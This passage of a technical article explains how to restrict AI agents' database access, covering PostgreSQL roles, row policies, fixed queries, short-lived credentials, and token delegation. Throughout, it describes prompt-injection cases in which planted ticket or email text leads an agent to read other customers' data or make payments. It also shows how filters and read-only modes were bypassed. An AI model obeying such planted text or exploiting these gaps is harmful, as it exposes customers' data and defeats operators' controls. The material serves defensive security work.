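
Web applications have run on a single powerful database account for decades, and most companies that do this have not lost their data. If this is acceptable for a website with millions of visitors, prohibiting it for an agent with twelve users seems odd.

The tracking page shows why the comparison is misleading. The website authorizes each request in its own code, applying the condition `customer_id = $2` every time a customer loads the page. Because of that check, the database can safely accept the website's queries without authorizing each customer itself. A free-form SQL tool removes the check but still uses the powerful account.

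The objection does show that some agents can share such an account. If an agent's only database tool is `get_order_status`, and the program fills in the customer's ID from a verified login, then planted text can't make the tool return another customer's order. Such an agent is close to an ordinary service, and its login is about as informative. Whether startup authentication is adequate therefore depends mainly on how much the program restricts the model's calls before they reach the database. The history of web applications is also less reassuring than the objection suggests. When an application had a SQL injection flaw and used a powerful account, an attacker could reach everything the account could access. An agent with a free-form SQL tool is exposed in this way from the start.

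A second objection is that the startup check is useful because it keeps out people who have no credential. Without such a check, the customer-records server that Zhou and colleagues found was open to anyone. Restricting which users can connect is essential, according to PostgreSQL's *Client Authentication*. A login also gives the database a role whose permissions it can check.

This objection is right, and it is a good reason to keep the login check. But the check cannot keep out text from a customer who files a support ticket, because that customer never connects to the database. The login does determine which role the connection gets, and PostgreSQL enforces that role's permissions on every query, including those caused by a planted instruction. If the role had been limited to the three pairs that a delivery question needs, the query at 10:15 would have failed, even though the login was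 over an hour old.

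## Narrowing what the database role may do

The support company can create a database role for delivery questions, in about thirty lines of SQL, instead of letting the agent use its application's role. PostgreSQL then checks each query against the new role's permissions, whether the query began with Maya's question or a stranger's ticket.

### A role for delivery questions

The administrator begins with a new role and three grants:

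```
CREATE ROLE delivery_agent LOGIN;

GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, order_id, body)
  ON tickets TO delivery_agent;
GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, status, carrier, shipped_at)
  ON orders TO delivery_agent;
GRANT INSERT (ticket_id, body)
  ON messages TO delivery_agent;
```

The first line creates an account that can log in once it has a password. The grants then give it access to only some columns of each table. If `orders` has 20 columns, the agent can read five of them but not the other 15, which include the payment reference and the customer's door code. It can add a message by supplying a ticket number and some text, but it can't set the author or date. If the administrator has revoked PostgreSQL's default privileges, the role also needs CONNECT on the database and USAGE on the schema, the named group of tables it works in.

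Column grants have an awkward side effect. If the model writes `SELECT * FROM orders`, PostgreSQL returns a permission error, because the star includes the 15 hidden columns. A view, which is a stored query that behaves like a table, avoids this:

```
CREATE VIEW order_status WITH (security_invoker = true) AS
  SELECT id, customer_id, status, carrier, shipped_at
  FROM orders;
GRANT SELECT ON order_status TO delivery_agent;
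```

The view contains only the readable columns, so `SELECT *` works. The `security_invoker` option, available since PostgreSQL 15, makes the database check the permissions of whoever queries the view. Without it, PostgreSQL uses the permissions of the view's owner. If that owner also owns `orders`, the view would bypass the row policies described next.

```
ALTER TABLE tickets  ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
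ALTER TABLE orders   ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE messages ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_tickets ON tickets FOR SELECT TO delivery_agent
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::bigint);
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT TO delivery_agent
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::bigint);
CREATE POLICY own_thread ON messages FOR INSERT TO delivery_agent
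  WITH CHECK (ticket_id IN (SELECT id FROM tickets));
```

`own_tickets` and `own_orders` show the agent only the rows whose `customer_id` matches the setting `app.customer_id`, which the company's application fills in before each query. `current_setting` reads the setting as text, and `::bigint` converts it to a number. If the setting is missing, the query returns an error instead of data.

The `own_thread` policy uses WITH CHECK, which tests new rows before PostgreSQL stores them, to let the agent add messages only to tickets it can see. PostgreSQL runs a policy's condition with the privileges of the user who sent the query, so the inner SELECT finds only the current customer's tickets.

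Turning on row-level security affects other roles too. If `support_app` doesn't own these tables, queries from the company's website will return no orders. The administrator can restore the role's access to `orders` with `CREATE POLICY app_all ON orders TO support_app USING (true)`, and must add a similar policy to each of the other two tables.

The last line limits how long a query may run:

```
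ALTER ROLE delivery_agent SET statement_timeout = '5s';
```

PostgreSQL has no equivalent setting to limit the number of rows, so the tool's own code should stop fetching after about 100. The timeout and the row limit both help prevent accidents, such as a query that joins every order to every message. They do little against a determined attacker who can get free-form SQL run, because that SQL can change the timeout or use a text-joining function to pack thousands of rows into one. A limit on the result's size in bytes is harder to evade. Supabase, for example, caps the output of its notebook tool at about 1 MB of rows per call.

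### What remains of the 160 pairs

The table follows one customer, who has placed three orders, through each step.

| The agent's access | Table-privilege pairs | Orders it can read | Columns per order | Order values it can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application's role | 160 | 200,000 | 20 | 4,000,000 |
| New role, whole-table grants | 3 | 200,000 | 20 | 4,000,000 |
| With column grants | 3 | 200,000 | 5 | 1,000,000 |
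| With row policies | 3 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

At the second row, the agent could still read every order the company had ever taken, although the work would look finished from the pair count alone. The row policies make the largest difference to `orders`. The whole-table grants matter most for everything else, because they put 37 tables, including salaries, out of the agent's reach.

The role has a few powers that the table doesn't list. By default, PostgreSQL lets every role run newly created functions, and a function's creator can make it run with the creator's own permissions. If a developer wrote a function this way to purge old customers, the delivery agent may be able to call it. An administrator should therefore check permissions on functions as well as tables.

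The narrow role also can't issue refunds. The company can create a second role for refunds and have the application choose between the two before the model starts work. That means maintaining a role for each kind of task, and a ticket that starts with a late parcel and becomes a refund request needs a new connection. This is still much less work than writing permissions for each instruction, and it keeps one role from gradually accumulating every permission, as usually happens.

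### Who tells the database which customer it is serving

The row policies rely on the value of `app.customer_id`, a custom setting that any PostgreSQL user can change. This causes no trouble if the application sets the value and then runs a fixed query. But if the model can write any SQL, a planted instruction can lead it to set a different customer's number and then read that customer's orders, which the policy would allow.

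Filtering the SQL for changes to settings is unreliable. *CVE-2026-85787* describes a PostgreSQL MCP server from AWS Labs whose list of prohibited operations omitted `set_config()`, a function that changes settings from inside an ordinary SELECT. Version 1.1.7 fixed this in June 2026.

A better design keeps the customer's number somewhere the agent can't write:

```
CREATE TABLE agent_task (login name PRIMARY KEY, customer_id bigint);
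GRANT SELECT ON agent_task TO delivery_agent;

ALTER POLICY own_orders ON orders USING (customer_id =
  (SELECT t.customer_id FROM agent_task t
   WHERE t.login = session_user));
```

The application records in `agent_task` which customer each login is serving, and the policy uses `session_user` to look up that customer's number. `session_user` is the role that logged in, and only a superuser can change it. The policy on `tickets` needs the same edit. The agent can read `agent_task` but not alter it, so the model can see only one customer's data, whatever SQL it writes.

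This is somewhat less convenient for the company. Two tasks that run at the same time need two logins, because each login can serve only one customer at a time, and the application has to update the table between tasks. The agent can also read a third table, though it contains only login names and customer numbers.

The protection also depends on whose identity the policy uses. Maya may look at every customer's orders, so under a policy tied to Maya, malicious text in one customer's ticket could expose all the other customers' orders. If the policy is tied to the customer who filed the ticket, an attacker can steal only their own order history.

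### Free SQL and fixed queries

The company could also take SQL away from the model. A developer writes the query in advance, and the agent gets a tool called `recent_orders`:

```
SELECT id, status, carrier, shipped_at FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = $1
ORDER BY shipped_at DESC LIMIT 20;
```

The application fills in `$1` from the ticket record. The model decides only when to call the tool, and the row limit is part of the query. Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* recommends this design for databases that hold many users' data. In its example, a chat agent has permission to read a whole orders table, and a user tricks it into using a general SQL tool to return someone else's orders. Telling the agent to enforce the access rules is typically not enough. The remedy is a tool such as `lookup_active_order`, with the user's identity set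 outside the agent's control.

Microsoft (2026) offers a similar arrangement in its SQL MCP Server, which exposes only the tables, fields and operations that a configuration file lists for each role. The operator still has to keep that list narrow. The simplified example in Microsoft's announcement gives anonymous callers every permission on the customers table.

Fixed queries make an agent less useful. Suppose a manager asks which carrier lost the most parcels in March. A model that can write its own SQL can answer at once if its role can read the data, but a model with only `recent_orders` can't answer until a developer writes another query. Summers and colleagues object to such designs because they require developers to predict all the data that future tasks will need.

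| | Free SQL, application's role | Free SQL, delivery role | Fixed queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the statement | The model | The model | A developer |
| What planted text can reach | All 160 pairs | One customer's tickets and orders, if the agent can't change the identity | Whatever the fixed queries return |
| A question nobody foresaw | Works at once | Works within the granted columns and rows | Waits for a developer |
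| Main upkeep | None | One role per kind of task | One tool per kind of question |

Fixed queries are the better choice for a bot that talks to customers, because customers ask a small range of questions and many of the bot's users are strangers. Free-form SQL makes sense for analysts, whose questions are hard to predict, but their agent should connect through a role that can read only the tables they work with.

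*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that answers questions such as "Show the distribution of salaries in department C" by writing SQL, running Python on the results and repeating these steps until it has an answer. An attacker may control the question or some of the database's contents. In the paper's safer design, the model writes the query and the Python code, the code processes the data, and the user sees the chart. No model reads the rows, including any instructions hidden in them.

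The agent then can't look at its results, notice that half the dates are missing and try again. A malicious question can still produce harmful SQL, because the model reads the question. They recommend running the Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the necessary connections. They consider it impractical to ask the user to approve every step, because the number of requests grows with every question and retry.

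"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes a stricter design, the action selector, in which the model only picks from a list of predefined actions and never sees the results. Instructions in the results therefore can't affect the agent, but the agent also can't explain the results to a customer.

### What read-only access stops

Some operators choose a simpler rule and let the agent read everything but change nothing. In the support database, this cuts the application's role from 160 pairs to 40, one SELECT for each table. The agent can no longer delete orders, drop tables or encrypt customers' email addresses for a ransom. It also can't copy stolen rows into a table that an attacker can see, which is how the tokens leaked in the Supabase demonstration.

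An attacker could use any of the 40 remaining pairs to steal data. The agent can still read the salary table, so a read-only connection doesn't remove the lethal trifecta if another tool, such as email, can send the rows out. An agent that answers customers directly doesn't need another tool, because its reply goes to the person who planted the instruction.

Read-only access can keep an agent from changing data while still letting it expose confidential information. An operator who wants to prevent both must limit which rows and columns the agent can read. Heavy read-only queries can also slow the database for everyone.

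### Supabase's restrictions

Supabase offers three restrictions on its MCP server, each of which the user sets in the server's web address:

| Setting | Effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `read_only=true` | Runs SQL as a read-only PostgreSQL user and disables tools that change things, such as those for deploying code | Reading data and passing it to another tool |
| `project_ref=<id>` | Limits the server to one project and removes the account tools | Everything in that project |
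| `features=<groups>` | Offers only the chosen groups of tools | Everything those tools can do |

The read-only mode is well designed because it relies on a database user rather than a filter on the SQL text. But Supabase says only that this user cannot write, not that it is restricted to particular tables, so anyone who wants to hide a table of secrets would have to do that separately. The tool groups also overlap. According to Supabase, the notebooks group lets an agent run stored SQL even when the database and debugging groups are switched off.

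These restrictions apply to the server and do not necessarily limit the login's permissions. A user who registers a client by hand currently has to grant it write access to every available scope, even if the address specifies read-only mode. Users who authenticate with a personal token, for example in automated builds, can instead limit the token to one project and to the permissions the tools need.

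In September 2025, Supabase wrote "Never connect AI agents directly to production data." Its current guidance is softer and allows a connection when the task requires evidence from production, with project scoping, read-only mode, few tool groups and the narrowest query that answers the question. Supabase also tells developers not to give the server to customers, because it works with the developer's permissions. The newer advice is probably more realistic, since developers can't investigate a live fault on a test copy. The older rule is still the better default for ordinary development, because an agent can't leak production data from a database that doesn't contain it.

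### Enforcing read-only access in the role

Some MCP servers enforce read-only access in their own code but connect with a role that can write. The best-known failure of this approach was in Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, which Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examined. The server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, where PostgreSQL blocks writes. But it accepted several statements in one call, so the SQL could end that transaction and then run an ordinary write, which succeeded because the role had permission.

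Someone reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's first release, and Datadog's engineers found it independently and reported it in April 2025. Anthropic fixed the source code in May and archived the project, but the published packages remained unpatched. In August 2025, people were still downloading the npm package about 21,000 times a week. The same flaw is probably behind Park's scenario with a supposedly read-only server.

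The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail* describes a similar failure in another database server, which did not properly enforce its read-only mode. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed another flaw in the AWS Labs server. In the server's default read-only mode, planted text could get a prohibited statement past its filter, and the statement could then run commands on the machine hosting the database. This worked only on customer-managed databases where the agent's role was a superuser or had the specific right to run programs on that machine.

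A SQL filter has to recognize every way of writing a harmful statement in a large and growing language. If the role lacks the permission a statement needs, the database rejects it however it is written. AWS calls a dedicated minimal role the strongest control because "the database itself enforces the boundary regardless of what SQL reaches it."

AWS also suggests forcing read-only transactions at the role level. In PostgreSQL, a session can switch this default off, so it helps prevent mistakes but can't replace withholding write permissions. Filters are still useful as a second layer because they can catch a careless query before it reaches the database.

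A narrow role doesn't protect against every flaw in the server. Datadog Security Labs showed that SQL from one call could set the timeout on a shared connection to one millisecond, which made slower queries fail for whoever used that connection next. Table permissions don't prevent this, but the corrected server does by accepting only one statement per call and closing the connection afterwards.

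### Can models respect permissions themselves?

An operator might try telling the model what the user is allowed to see instead of narrowing the database role. Two studies tested this approach with honest questions and no attacker.

In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and Yang (2026) extended three existing tests in which models turn questions into SQL. A language model invented plausible roles, such as sales analyst, for 53 databases, with permissions for particular columns and operations. Four people with database experience reviewed the roles. Pairing every question with every role gave 21,502 cases. Each model tested received the question, the role's permissions and a description of the database, and had to write a permitted query or refuse. A program determined the right decision by listing the columns that a reference query uses.

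The table shows some of the 13 models. A violation is a query that breaks the role's policy, or any answer to a question the model should have refused.

| Model | Violations, Spider | Violations, BIRD | Violations, LiveSQLBench | Wrong refusals, LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% | 8.6% |
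| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% | 3.8% |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% | 0.3% |

LiveSQLBench has the largest databases and the strictest roles, and the correct response in 76% of its cases is to refuse. Snowflake-R1-7b, a model built for writing SQL, behaved as if there were no policy. The strongest models did far better but still broke the rules in more than one in eight cases.

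These figures overstate the danger of a leak. When GPT-5-mini answered BIRD's 1,534 questions, it committed about 194 violations, but 126 of them used only permitted columns. The model should have refused those questions, and its answers were probably wrong, but they exposed no forbidden data. It requested forbidden columns in about 69 cases, or 4.5% of the questions, which is still too many if nothing behind the model checks the query.

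Hiding the forbidden columns from the description didn't reliably reduce violations. The violation rate fell from 49.9% to 40.1% for DeepSeek V3.2's non-reasoning version, but rose from 12.7% to 26.8% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini requested real but forbidden columns in 144 cases, about twice as often as before, even though it had to guess their names. It also answered more questions that it should have refused, using whatever columns it could see.

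Training small models on the rules made them refuse too often. A version of Llama 3 built for SQL cut its violation rate on Spider from about 50% to under 6%, but it wrongly refused 20% of all cases. The share of permitted questions it answered correctly and within the rules fell from 61% to 45%.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals*, an earlier study by Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), gave each database four roles, from full access down to a few harmless tables. It compared a single model that both decides whether to refuse and writes the SQL, a pair in which a second model checks the first one's query against the policy, and small models with extra training. It scored refusals with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that were refused.

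Adding a second model as a checker raised GPT-4o-mini's score on BIRD from 0.70 to 0.85. The pair caught about 95% of the forbidden requests, but 22% of its refusals were mistakes. A version of Mistral-7B trained on Spider's rules scored 0.93 on Spider but only 0.66 on BIRD. Every design scored lower with long policies. The checker's score fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones, which is discouraging for a company with hundreds of tables.

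Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But both studies graded the models with ordinary programs that compare a query's tables and columns with a list of permissions. A database makes the same comparison each time it runs a query, and its accuracy doesn't fall as the list grows. Fei and Yang also conclude that a deterministic check outside the model has to enforce the rules.

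Their results still give a reason to tell the model about its permissions. If the database rejects a query, the user gets an error instead of an answer. A model that has been told its permissions can look for an allowed way to answer or explain why it can't.

### Controlling where the data goes

Grants and row policies control what a role may read, but some rules depend on how a query uses the data. A hospital might let an analyst read patients' records for statistics but prohibit any result based on fewer than three patients. Summers and colleagues propose that databases enforce such rules themselves, an approach they call data flow control. Their early version, FlowGuard, identifies which stored rows contributed to each row of a result and checks that combination against a policy.

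One of their policies addresses prompt injection. It assumes that every table has a column recording whether someone has cleaned or checked the row:

```
POLICY OVER T
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

For any query on table `T`, FlowGuard drops each result row that draws on an unchecked row, so the agent sees text that a stranger wrote only after someone approves it.

This policy would have blocked the Supabase demonstration, but it would also have hidden every new support ticket from an agent whose job is to read them. The suggested checks, such as human review or a search for suspicious patterns, are either slow or easy to fool. The policy is better suited to an agent that summarizes shop products, because staff can approve each description once.

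FlowGuard may be more useful against errors. A policy can require that a user's status changes only from "Created" to "Verified", which an ordinary UPDATE grant can't express. The support company could use a similar rule to stop an agent from marking a refund as paid before someone approves it.

FlowGuard enforces policies by rewriting each query before it runs. This added almost no time to most of the standard benchmark queries tested, while methods that record the full origin of every row added at least ten times as much. The test used a small database and one simple policy, but a company might need thousands of policies.

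FlowGuard also checks one query at a time, so an agent can break a rule over several queries that each pass its check. It has no control over results after they leave the database, so it can't stop the agent from pasting a permitted row into an email. Summers and colleagues want other tools to enforce data flow policies too, but they haven't yet worked out how one policy could follow data across databases, networks and agents.

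## Replacing standing passwords with short-lived credentials

The role `delivery_agent` has few permissions, but it still logs in with a password, and anyone who copies that password can use it until an administrator changes it. The company can instead use an issuer, a separate service that gives the agent a new credential when it needs to log in. Each credential expires within minutes or hours, and nobody has to keep a database password in a settings file.

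### Temporary database users in Vault

Vault is a program from HashiCorp that stores secrets and issues temporary ones. HashiCorp's *Database secrets engine* describes how it creates database users on request. An administrator first gives Vault its own database user, with the right to create, change and delete other users. HashiCorp recommends having Vault change that user's password immediately, so that no person knows it. The administrator then writes a template of SQL for Vault to run. HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets for database credential management* shows one for PostgreSQL, which the support company could adapt:

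```
CREATE ROLE "{{name}}" LOGIN PASSWORD '{{password}}'
  VALID UNTIL '{{expiration}}';
GRANT delivery_agent TO "{{name}}";
```

Every user that Vault creates from this template is a member of `delivery_agent` and inherits its grants and row policies. A login then works like this:

1. The agent process proves its identity to Vault and receives a Vault token, which lets it request credentials from this template.
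2. The process requests a database credential.
3. Vault logs in to PostgreSQL as its own user, fills in the template with a new name and a random password, and runs it.
4. Vault returns the name and password with a lease, a record of how long they last. In HashiCorp's example the lease lasts one hour, and the process can renew it for up to 24 hours in total.
5. The process connects to PostgreSQL as the new user.
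6. When the lease ends, Vault revokes the user. On PostgreSQL it normally removes the user's permissions and deletes it, so a connection that is still open should also lose access to the tables.

HashiCorp notes that separate usernames make investigations easier, because the username in a suspicious log entry identifies one running copy of a program. They also suit the row policies that use `agent_task`, because Vault can create a separate login for each simultaneous task. The application only has to record each new username and customer number before the agent's first query. These logins don't inherit settings such as the five-second timeout from the roles they belong to, so the template should set the timeout too.

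For programs that can't handle changing usernames, Vault can keep one database user and change its password on a schedule, such as every Saturday. Everyone with permission to read that password still shares one account.

### Login tokens from a cloud provider

*IAM database authentication for MariaDB, MySQL, and PostgreSQL*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a different approach, in which the database user is permanent but a temporary token replaces its password. To set this up, an administrator uses IAM, AWS's system for managing identities and permissions, to let the program's AWS identity connect as one named database user. The administrator also grants that user the `rds_iam` role. PostgreSQL then requires a token for that user, so old copies of its password stop working.

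To log in, the program uses its AWS identity to generate a signed string of at least about 1 KB, which it presents in place of a password. If the program runs on one of AWS's virtual machines, the identity can come from the machine, so the developer doesn't have to store a secret. Google Cloud's *Log in using IAM database authentication* describes a similar method, in which the program presents an access token as its password and connector software can fetch the tokens automatically. *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023) gives the lifetime of a Google user's access token as one hour. Administrators can revoke it sooner, which usually takes effect in a few seconds.

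| | Vault with PostgreSQL | AWS login token |
|---|---|---|
| What is temporary | The database user and its password | The proof of identity at login |
| Lifetime | 1 hour, renewable up to 24 hours in HashiCorp's example | 15 minutes |
| What happens at expiry | Vault removes the user | New logins fail, but open connections continue |
| Name in the database log | A new one for each credential | The same one for every program that uses the account |

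AWS's monitoring and audit services, CloudWatch and CloudTrail, don't log these logins, so an investigator may have trouble finding out which program used the account. AWS also advises using the tokens for fewer than 200 new connections per second, because the extra work can slow logins down. For busier applications, it suggests pooling connections so that the database checks tokens less often.

### How long a stolen credential stays useful

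If a credential lasts for a time L and is equally likely to leak at any moment, the leak happens halfway through on average, which leaves the thief L/2 to use it.

| Credential | Lifetime | Average time left after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Password that the company changes every 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |
| Vault user, renewed to the 24-hour limit | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Vault user without renewal | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
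| AWS login token | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

A thief can use the password for 8,640 times as long as the login token. The difference matters even more when the thief needs time to find the copy. Under the same assumption, the chance that a credential with lifetime L still works after a delay D is 1 − D/L, or zero if D is longer than L. If a thief finds the copy an hour after the leak, the 90-day password has a 99.95% chance of still working and the login token has none. Expiry therefore works best against copies in logs and old conversations, which may go unread for weeks.

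Leaks probably happen more often early in a credential's life, when people are creating the password and pasting it into settings files. A thief who gets it at that point has nearly the full 90 days to use it. Judging by GitGuardian's figures on old secrets, many companies also never change their passwords, so the real gap is often larger than the table shows.

The arithmetic also holds only if the thief steals only one token. Malware that stays on the agent's machine can steal each new token as it arrives.

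### Harm that expiry does not prevent

Expiry does little against prompt injection, because the model reads the planted text while the process has a valid credential or can fetch a new one automatically. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and a 15-minute token lasts a hundred times longer. Shorter tokens would not solve this, because a credential has to last long enough for at least one query, and one query can drop a table.

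A short lifetime could still have prevented the PocketOS deletion. If the forgotten token for web domains had expired when the domain work ended, Railway would have refused the deletion request. Expiry limits how many forgotten credentials an agent can find, but it doesn't restrict the credential the agent is meant to use.

A short-lived administrator credential still carries administrator privileges. If the Vault template granted `support_app` instead of `delivery_agent`, each temporary user would have all 160 table-privilege pairs for an hour, and copying the salary table takes only seconds.

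The issuer does, however, create a useful moment to choose permissions, because the application knows the task by then. AWS's Security Token Service (STS), which issues temporary credentials for an AWS role, accepts a session policy with each request. AWS defines the result as an intersection:

```
P(session) = P(role) ∩ P(session policy)
```

A session policy can therefore remove permissions but never add them. The support company could create an AWS role that can log in to the database as either `delivery_agent` or `refund_agent`. For a late parcel, the application would attach a policy that names only `delivery_agent`. A planted request for a refund would fail because the agent's session can't log in as `refund_agent`. This works only if the agent process can't request a second session.

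### Narrowing access when agents delegate

An agent often passes part of a task to a sub-agent. Surapani and colleagues write that, in a well-formed system, authority should only shrink as it passes down the chain. Several OAuth extensions help with this.

RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, lets a program trade one token for another. The main agent sends the user's token to the authorization server, optionally with its own, and requests a new token for one service, with fewer scopes than the original. It then passes only the new token to the sub-agent. The server controls what it issues, so the exchange narrows access only if someone has configured the server to do that.

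The new token can include an optional `act` field, defined in RFC 8693, that names the program acting for the user and can also list earlier programs. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) therefore goes too far in objecting that the token has no record of the original chain of authorization. But the standard bars services from using the earlier names to decide on access.

RFC 9396 covers rich authorization requests, which replace a broad label such as `orders:read` with a structured description of the access:

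```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "order_lookup",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "4417"
}]
```

The company would have to define the `order_lookup` type, and the service that receives the token would have to enforce it. If an MCP server checks the action but ignores the order number, the agent can still read every order.

RFC 9449 binds a token to a pair of cryptographic keys. The program creates the pair and keeps the private key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the program signs a short statement containing the HTTP method, the web address, the time and a unique number. A thief who copies the token can't sign this statement without the private key. But the signature doesn't cover the request body, which for an MCP call contains the tool's arguments. If a planted instruction led the agent to make a call,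 the program would sign that call too.

With OAuth, only the authorization server can narrow a token. Other kinds of token let the holder add restrictions without contacting a server. Macaroons, which date from 2014, work this way, but a service needs the issuer's secret to check one, so any service that can check a macaroon can also forge one. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), from March 2026, avoids this with public-key signatures. For Maya's question about order 4417, it could work as follows:

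1. The company's application signs the first block of the token. It allows the main agent to read tickets and orders and add messages, for 30 minutes and with at most two handovers.
2. The main agent gives the order lookup to a sub-agent. It adds a block, signed with its own key, that names both agents, limits the sub-agent to reading orders and states the purpose.
3. The sub-agent sends the whole chain with its tool call. The MCP server checks every signature and rejects the chain if any block allows more than the one before it.

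This would stop the invoice attack that Surapani and colleagues describe, in which a planted email leads a finance sub-agent to make a payment. The chain would begin with permission to read the inbox, so no later block could add permission to make payments. This works only if the payment tool accepts nothing but the chain, since a sub-agent with its own standing payment credential could otherwise use that instead.

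Prakash found that AIP adds little overhead. Each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a simple token for one agent takes 0.049 milliseconds in Rust. In a test with several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. The protocol also rejected all 600 attempted attacks in six categories, such as exceeding the permitted number of handovers. This shows that the checks work as designed, but not how well AIP limits an agent that follows planted text within its permissions.

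Someone also has to choose the first block's permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that some systems rely on a model to match the scope to the task. Cryptography prevents a sub-agent from widening that scope, but can't correct one that was too broad to begin with. PostgreSQL doesn't interpret AIP tokens, so the MCP server must also translate each chain into a suitable database role.

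### One credential for each approved action

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, go further and create a new identity for each change that an agent wants to make. Their broker, from June 2026, manages cloud infrastructure. In their example, an agent asks to open port 443 in a firewall for a range of addresses. The request goes through these steps:

1. A separate approval system checks the request against company policy and signs a certificate that states the exact operation, target and arguments.
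2. The broker checks that the certificate is genuine, current and unused, and that it matches the request.
3. The broker looks at the live system. If someone has removed the relevant part of the network since the approval, the broker refuses.
4. The broker obtains a temporary credential for that operation, makes the change itself and records the result.

The agent never receives the credential. AWS permissions can restrict a session to one firewall group but may not be able to specify the port, so the broker checks such details itself.

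He and Yu give the credentials' lifetimes as 900 seconds on AWS and 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running programs in containers. AWS's *AssumeRole* confirms that 900 seconds is the minimum for a role session. But Kubernetes' *Projected Volumes* gives a minimum of 600 seconds for the tokens Kubernetes places in containers, and *validation* (2025), the code that checks token requests, sets the same minimum. Kubernetes documented this limit in 2021, before the release of the version He and Yu used. A standard cluster should therefore reject a request for a 60-second token, and a leaked token would probably last at least ten times as long as they state.

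On AWS, the broker needs a credential for a fraction of a second but receives one that lasts 15 minutes. He and Yu rely on narrow permissions to limit what someone could do with it in the remaining time.

The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes and 136.9 milliseconds on AWS. The AWS delay included 85.3 milliseconds to check the live system and 46.7 to obtain the credential. AWS began to reject credential requests above about 240 per second. This limit doesn't matter for firewall changes, which are rare, but it could matter for a company that wants a new AWS credential for every query.

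He and Yu also ran 1,000 tests for each of nine failures, such as a reused certificate or a request that didn't match its approval. The broker blocked them all. But it can't check whether an approved change is sensible, so it will carry out a harmful one if the approval system approves it by mistake. It also controls only changes, so data can still leak through an agent's own read access.

### Work that continues after revocation

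Administrators sometimes need to withdraw access before a credential expires. Within one issuer, this can be simple. When an administrator revokes a token in OpenBao, an open-source version of Vault, OpenBao also revokes every lease created with that token. Vault administrators can also revoke all of a role's credentials at once, as HashiCorp shows. Kubernetes can tie a token to a pod, a group of containers that run together, so that the token is valid only while the pod exists (Kubernetes' *KEP-1205*). A company that starts a pod for each task can therefore make the token invalid when the task ends, even if it has not yet expired.

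Revoking a long-running agent's token may not stop work the agent has already scheduled in other systems. Suppose Maya's agent schedules a midnight export of customer records through a service that runs jobs with its own database credential. At 18:00, an administrator revokes the agent's token and stops its process. The export still runs because the service had already accepted the job and no longer needs the agent's token.

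Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, studied this problem in September 2026. They show why the usual signs that an agent has stopped are not enough:

| What the administrator sees | What may still be active |
|---|---|
| The service confirms a cancellation | Work already under way, and tasks passed to other agents |
| The agent process has exited | Queued messages, timers and jobs on other machines |
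| The issuer has revoked the token | Credentials derived from it, and operations that services already accepted |
| One service has no work left | Messages on their way to or from another service |

Deleting everything the agent touched would be wrong too, because a shared worker may also be doing a job for someone whose permission is still valid. Zhu and Wang's procedure starts by marking the original permission as retired, so no issuer can create new credentials under it. Each service then installs a fence, a check that rejects any operation relying on the retired permission. The services account for the remaining work, including messages in transit, and either close each item or link it to another valid permission. A verifier reports success only if the records are complete and consistent. If evidence is missing, it reports "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't change that to success.

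In the tests, an operation that the agent had already scheduled still went through in all three runs without a fence. Two of these runs only cancelled the task, and the other only retired the permission. The fence blocked the operation in all four runs that used one, including one after a restart and one with an outdated process. All 17 test scenarios ended as expected, but none involved real cloud providers. The method also needs support from every service that might hold leftover work. If a service can't install a fence, report its pending work or guarantee that the work has expired, the result is indeterminate.

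Few companies could follow the whole procedure today, but the rest can still keep a list of the jobs and credentials each agent creates and cancel these along with the agent's own token. The job service should also check the original permission when a job runs, not only when it accepts the job.

### Renewal, outages and the first secret

A task can last longer than its credential. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* explains that a program must renew a lease before it ends, and that the new period starts at renewal. After the 24-hour maximum in HashiCorp's example, the program needs a new username and password. A local MCP server usually reads its connection string once, at launch. If that string contains a temporary password, the server can't log in again after the password expires until someone restarts it with a new one. To avoid restarts, the server, or a program in front of it, has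 to fetch credentials itself. A database operation that takes hours may also fail partway through if Vault removes its user.

The issuer also has to stay available. If Vault goes down, programs can't get new credentials, and existing ones stop working as their leases run out. With one-hour leases, an outage of a few minutes would mainly affect new tasks, but a two-hour outage would stop every agent. He and Yu describe their broker as a single point of failure because agents can't change anything while it is down. They suggest running several copies in different locations and keeping a separate emergency login that only people can use. The issuer is also a valuable target, because someone who takes over Vault can use its database user to create others.

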